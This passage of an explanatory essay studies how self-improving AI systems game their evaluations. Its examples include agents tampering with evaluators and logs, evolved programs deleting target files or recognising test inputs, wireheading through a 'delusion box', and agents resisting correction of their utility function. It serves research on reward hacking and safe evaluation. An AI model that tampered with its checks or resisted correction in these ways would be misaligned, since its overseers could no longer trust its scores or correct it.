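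Replacing the reviewer helped only a little on this measure. The writing agents still got about 90% of their papers past their own reviewers, though those reviewers agreed more often with the known decisions. Iacob and colleagues got better results when they also collected the machine-written papers that an old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted human and machine-written papers at similar rates of around 30%. Accuracy on human papers fell from 84% to 80%, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

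A grader that develops alongside an agent can still favour it. In a test on 20 Olympiad problems, the system's own grader gave full marks to 60% of the answers from the system's best proof-writing agent, while two other graders gave full marks to 40% and 45%. All three gave full marks to 55% of the answers from a human-designed program. The difference is only three or four problems, but it is in the direction one would expect if the grader favoured its own system's agent.

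The main coding result is also weaker than it looks. The system's best agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks and the comparison system's best solved 75.0%, a difference of only two tasks out of 28. The judges the system used before finding this agent accepted at least 92% of the patches that failed their tests, even though each new judge had done better on the known examples. Iacob and colleagues say that such judges gave the search almost no signal. The judges' scores therefore can't explain much of the gain, though work on the judges may have improved code the agent shared with them.

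The final judge accepted 21% of the failing patches but only 35% of the passing ones. It was the first judge that could distinguish the two to any useful degree, which the researchers knew because the benchmark's own tests had checked every patch. Paper writing has no such tests, so the method there depends on known examples, which people wrote before the agents began to optimise against the judge. A judge can score well on those examples and still accept nearly everything the agents produce.

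## Does theory say that gaming is inevitable?

No theorem shows that every self-improving system will game its evaluation. But theorems do show that nearly every imperfect score can be gamed, and simple probability suggests that a loop that tries enough candidates will find a way to do so. The damage depends on how large and common the exploits are and whether the system can access its evaluator. The theory is consistent with results like AIDE²'s, where agents selected on private scores also improved on outside benchmarks.

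### How selection finds exploits

Take a loop that generates 100 candidate changes in each round and keeps the one with the highest score. The honest gains average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so many candidates make the system slightly worse. Each candidate also has a 2% chance of carrying an exploit that adds 0.3 to its score and nothing to its real performance. The chance that at least one candidate carries the exploit is:

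1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

The best of 100 honest candidates should gain about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.125. A candidate with the exploit scores 0.3 on average and beats the best honest one more than 99% of the time. The loop therefore keeps an exploit in about 87% of rounds. The result changes with the number of candidates:

| Candidates per round | Chance that an exploit is present | Expected best honest gain | Average real gain of the version kept |
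|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.077 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.125 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.162 | 0.09 |

Going from 10 candidates to 100 makes the real result worse, because a candidate with the exploit usually scores highest and is otherwise ordinary. With 1,000 candidates, about 20 have the exploit. The loop picks the best of those 20, which tends to have a good real gain as well, though its score is still 0.3 too high.

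That recovery happens only because the exploit adds a fixed bonus. If the exploit instead set the score to the maximum, for example by overwriting the accuracy with 1.0, the loop would have no basis for choosing among the 20, and the average real gain would fall to about zero.

Rarer exploits delay the problem. If only 0.2% of candidates carry an exploit, the chance that at least one does is 18% among 100 candidates but 86% among 1,000. Smaller exploits also do less harm. At the original rate of 2%, an exploit worth 0.05 instead of 0.3 would win only about one round in seven, because good honest candidates would often score higher.

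A held-out check that rejects nine exploits in ten has the same effect as making them ten times rarer. The loop then keeps an exploit in about 18% of rounds, and the average real gain recovers to about 0.10. But over 20 rounds, the chance that at least one exploit gets past the check is:

1 − 0.998^2000 ≈ 0.98

Selection works better when the deciding score comes from held-out tests on which the exploit adds no points. Selection then no longer favours the exploit, and the expected gain returns to 0.125. About 2% of the winners will still have the exploit by chance.

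*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that an incomplete evaluation doesn't by itself prove that gaming must occur. The example is consistent with this, since its result depends on the 2% and the 0.3, which designers seldom know in advance.

### Evolved programs that cheated

Programs with no understanding have gamed their evaluations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs by random mutation and selection. One came from Charles Ofria of Michigan State University, who studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time.

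Ofria wanted to know how the organisms adapted to high mutation rates, so he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise again.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test but copied themselves quickly everywhere else. Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. Performing certain tasks sped up copying, and the organisms evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally solved the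 problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the population itself and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

As far as the account shows, the organisms never altered the test. They first beat it by recognising it, and later because it sampled their behaviour only once.

An experiment in automatic program repair scored programs by how closely their output matched a target stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores while still plainly broken. One of them had tampered with the evaluation by deleting the target files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when it found no files. Other programs got full marks too, so the deletion gave the program no advantage over them. Giving each program a fresh copy of the files would have kept one program from ruining the evaluator for the whole population.

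Fixing a flawed score can also open a new loophole. The researcher Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and first measured how high their centre of gravity rose. Some evolved into towers that never moved. He then measured how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Evolution produced a tall pole with a heavy top, which scored nearly ten times the usual amount by falling over and swinging its foot into the air.

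"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution", by Lehman and colleagues, contains 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so it can't show how often evolved programs cheat. It reports that in the program-repair cases, researchers eventually got working programs by improving the scoring or banning certain behaviour.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

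Regressional Goodhart is the familiar effect of luck on a winning score. If a score equals the real gain plus a random error, and both have an average of zero and a normal distribution, the real gain to expect is:

expected real gain = measured gain × (variance of real gains) / (variance of real gains + variance of errors)

If real gains and errors vary equally, a measured gain of 0.12 corresponds to an expected real gain of 0.06. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this overstatement "cannot be avoided", while *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it seems the easiest kind to beat, using Bayes' rule. Both are right, because every noisy score overstates its winners, but designers can use the formula to discount the score. If the noise affects all candidates equally, the highest scorer is still the best choice.

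Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into conditions where the score no longer tracks the aim. In one example from Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost at once got nearly perfect results. The software had evolved to apply enormous braking forces. Forces that large, unlike small ones, could overflow the variable that stored them, so the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero.

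Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between the score and the aim. The simplest case is changing the score directly, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. Evaluator tampering fits this category, including when the Darwin Gödel Machine agent removed the markers. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals, such as the people who supposedly bred cobras in colonial India to collect a bounty on dead ones. Eurisko's H59 and the evolved programs didn't need such goals to game their scores.

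The four variants explain why a score and an aim diverge, but not whether further selection is useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how likely very large errors are. Harm is more likely when the tail is long. In the worked example, ordinary noise would only have made the winner's score too high, whereas a rare error of 0.3 put an average candidate in place of the best honest one.

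*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under conditions the paper calls very general, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once as optimisation of a proxy increases. The turning point after which more optimisation lowers the true reward is called the "hacking threshold". In the worked example, however, the average real gain turns twice: it rises from zero with one candidate to 0.063 with ten, falls to 0.040, and then rises to 0.09. The theorem's conditions must therefore exclude an exploit with a fixed bonus, so a designer can't rely on stopping at a single threshold without checking them.

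### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact condition. They consider policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and write J(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns. Two reward functions, such as a true one and a proxy, are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

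A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise it while lowering the true reward. If no switch can do this, the proxy is unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. It may score two outcomes equally when the owner prefers one, but it never ranks the worse outcome higher.

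That holds only if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can act at random, one policy might clean the attic half the time while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores these policies 0.5 and 0, but their values to the owner are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the available policies include every small variation around some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same score or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof relies on total reward being a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If the proxy's weights and the true reward's weights point in different directions, some small change in behaviour raises one total and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because they also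 include every small variation around some policy.

If the set of policies is finite, however, a useful unhackable proxy exists, meaning one that neither scores all policies equally nor copies the true ranking. The proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies tie, just before they would swap places in the ranking. The reward at that point is an unhackable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction: the theorem fails if the policies differ along only one line, because any two rewards must then rank them identically, rank them in reverse or not distinguish them at all.

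A loop that chooses among programs of limited length has a finite set of options, so the finite theorem seems more relevant, though Skalse and colleagues proved it only for simple, finite environments. The theorem is of limited help because building the proxy requires knowing which ties are harmless, and designers who knew the true reward that well would have little need of a proxy. Also, if any available program can overwrite its own score, the recorded score will rank that program too highly. Locking the evaluator removes such programs from the set, and is one of the remedies the theory supports. Another is to limit how hard the system optimises.

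The definition is also very strict, because one misranked pair of policies among billions makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would ever find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In their example, a robot is rewarded for washing dishes. That reward would give a low score to solving climate change, which human values would rate highly, but the mismatch isn't a practical concern for a dishwashing robot. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that knowing a proxy is hackable doesn't reveal whether the resulting policy will be beneficial or harmful.

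*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, gives a less strict definition. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse than the reference on the true reward. For a self-improving system, the natural reference is the starting agent. The system could then exaggerate its progress considerably without the proxy counting as hackable, provided it ended up better than it began.

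A system that tests itself in simulation, as Eurisko did with its fleets, can face similar problems when the score is sound but the simulation is inaccurate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that an inaccurate model of the environment will misrank some policies whenever the set of available policies includes all the small variations. For models, even a finite set of policies gives no general guarantee that misranking can be avoided. The paper does derive a limited planning horizon within which large misrankings can't occur.

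### What would a proof of improvement guarantee?

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, avoids noisy tests by demanding proof. His machine begins with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of future rewards. The proof searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof that:

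utility of switching to the new code now > utility of continuing to search

The machine runs the new code, which may rewrite anything, including the proof searcher, only after it finds this proof. The proof has to show that switching now is better than continuing to search, which might turn up a better rewrite later. It also has to account for every later rewrite that this one makes possible. Schmidhuber concludes that each accepted rewrite is globally optimal in this sense, given the utility function and provided the axioms are consistent.

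This would rule out several of the failures described so far. The machine wouldn't accept a rewrite because of a lucky test result, since that isn't a proof. It would also reject a change that helps now but damages its ability to improve later. It can change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

A Gödel machine's proof doesn't establish that its utility function matches what the designers want. The machine could easily prove that adding Eurisko's H59 would help if its utility were the total Worth of its heuristics, but it could never validly prove this if its utility were the number of valuable discoveries. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, and that the machine might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

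The machine also receives its rewards through its inputs. If it could prove that taking control of those inputs would bring more reward than doing its task, it would be allowed to do so. Its axioms about the environment could be wrong too, in which case a valid proof would guarantee nothing about the real environment.

In practice, useful proofs are hard to find. To prove that an agent should view part of a file instead of the whole file, someone would have to formalise how a language model responds to bug reports. Gödel's incompleteness theorem means that some true improvements have no proof, and a real machine must also ignore any whose proof it can't find in time. Schmidhuber argues that these limits shouldn't worry us, because humans can't do much without a proof either. The Darwin Gödel Machine is evidence against this, since its agents made that change to file viewing without a proof,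 and tests on a second benchmark supported the gains. Dropping the proof requirement made such improvements possible, but it also allowed errors that a proof would have excluded.

A proof of immediate gain would be weaker still. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) analyses agents that make a change only when they can prove it immediately raises their utility, and finds a tension between this rule and the ability to keep learning. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) explains that such changes can expand the range of models the agent might adopt until success on a sample no longer implies success on new cases. A program that stores another answer after every failure provably improves its record each time but learns nothing general. The standard guarantees hold only if the capacity of all the models the agent can reach has a fixed limit.

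### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied what ideal agents would do if they could corrupt their inputs. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them, and asked which of four kinds of agent would use it.

An agent that maximises reward would set its reward signal to the maximum. It may be unsure at first whether the box exists. If P is its probability that the box works, and r is the average reward it expects without the box (on a scale from 0 to 1), it will use the box at the latest when:

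P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.5 will do so once it is 67% sure of the box. At an honest reward of 0.9, the threshold rises to 91% because the agent has less to gain. A sufficiently certain agent will always do so unless its honest reward is perfect.

An agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations would use the box to fake those observations, and one rewarded for correct predictions would use it to feed itself a predictable signal. Only the agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it has programmed itself. Ring and Orseau also point out that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine wouldn't prevent an agent from using the box. They argue for their results and give proofs only where possible, and their agents are so idealised that no computer could run them.

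*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes, as a remedy, calculating utility from the agent's model of the environment instead of from its raw observations. An agent that understood the delusion box would then know that faking an observation leaves the environment unchanged. This requires an accurate model, but the paper argues that an agent with a bad model would have simpler and more serious problems, such as picking up a pistol it mistook for a hair dryer.

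The practical counterpart is to score the system's actual state rather than its report of that state. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, that would have meant recording each tool call outside the agent instead of relying on the agent's log.

### Would an agent change its own goal?

An agent might also alter the function that evaluates its inputs. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The agent can type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Whether it does so depends on how it values the future.

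What they call a hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. Suppose it counts each step at 90% of the value of the one before, and honest play earns 0.5 per step. Honest play is then worth 5 in total:

0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5

After the change, every step is worth 1 and the total is 10, so the agent makes the change and no longer has chess as a goal.

A realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function and predicts how its changed self would behave. Because the changed self would have no reason to win, the change is worth less than 5 by the present function, and the agent leaves that function alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will still act optimally by the original utility function. The agent may still make harmless changes, for example to run faster.

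An agent must judge outcomes by its present utility function and also consider how modifying itself would change its future actions. If it ignores that effect, it is indifferent to self-modification and could damage itself by accident.

The theorem doesn't cover tampering with inputs. Everitt and colleagues say that the realistic chess agent might still alter the chess program so that it reports wins. The agent will also defend a badly chosen utility function against designers who try to correct it.

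The self-improving systems described here don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because a language model or mutation produces each change and a selection rule decides whether to keep it. But the distinction still applies to the loop. If a change alters the evaluator or its records, and the loop uses the altered version to score the new system, the loop behaves like the hedonistic agent. The marker-removing agent got its perfect score this way. The realistic alternative is to score every new version with the evaluator and record-keeping code from before the change. That would also keep a bad evaluator in place, so people outside the loop would still need to be able to repair it.

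### Is the cause search or access?

These results support two explanations of gaming. The search explanation is that enough optimisation against any imperfect score leads to gaming. The access explanation is that serious gaming happens because designers leave the evaluator, or the records it reads, where the system can change them.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* makes the strongest claim about search. It starts from five assumptions, including that quality has many dimensions and that evaluation covers only some of them, and derives that an optimised agent will put too little effort into the unmeasured dimensions. It treats this as a permanent feature of optimisation. It also argues that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent has, because the number of possible tool combinations grows faster than the number of tests. 100 tools form 4,950 pairs, and 1,000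 tools form 499,500. If designers can run 20 tests per tool and use one for each pair, the share of pairs tested falls from 40% to 4%.

However, an agent that puts too little effort into unmeasured qualities isn't always gaming its evaluation. If it writes correct but untidy code, it may have improved in just the way its score indicates. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) states the search explanation more directly: the gap between score and quality is a property of the proxy, widens with optimisation and doesn't depend on intent. SpecBench offers some support, since its worst gaps often widened in later steps of the search even though the agents couldn't see or change the hidden tests.

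The best reply from the access side is that a loop may never find the exploits that are possible in theory. A real loop tries a limited number of candidates, and an imperfect score can still guide it to real improvements. By Laidlaw's standard, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent was a success, because it also beat the starting agent on a benchmark that had played no part in its selection. Strictly, though, Laidlaw's definition concerns the policy that maximises the proxy, which no real loop reaches. The failures that made scores meaningless mostly came through access that engineers know how to block. H59 wrote in the list that determined its credit, and the program-repair candidate deleted the files that defined a correct answer.

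The best reply from the search side is that no clear line separates a weak test from a reachable evaluator. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats tampering as one more strategy for exploiting the gap between proxy and true reward. Skalse and colleagues also call the distinction imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise any tampering whose effects it can observe. Dharna and colleagues sort their anecdotes partly by whether an AI gamed its training signal or broke the limits of its environment, but say their categories overlap somewhat. Every evaluator has to read something the system produces, so the system always has a way to influence it. The Self-Taught Optimizer, for example, got an accuracy of over 1000% just by returning its answers in an unexpected shape.

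The search side is right that locking an evaluator can't make an imperfect score safe under unlimited search. The access side better explains why some failures were so large. A system facing a weak test usually still has to do some of the work, while one that writes its own score doesn't have to do any. In the worked example, more search means more candidates, and more access means larger and more common exploits. If locking the evaluator cut the share of candidates with an exploit from 2% to 0.02%, the loop could try 10,000 candidates instead of 100 with about the same risk of finding an exploit.
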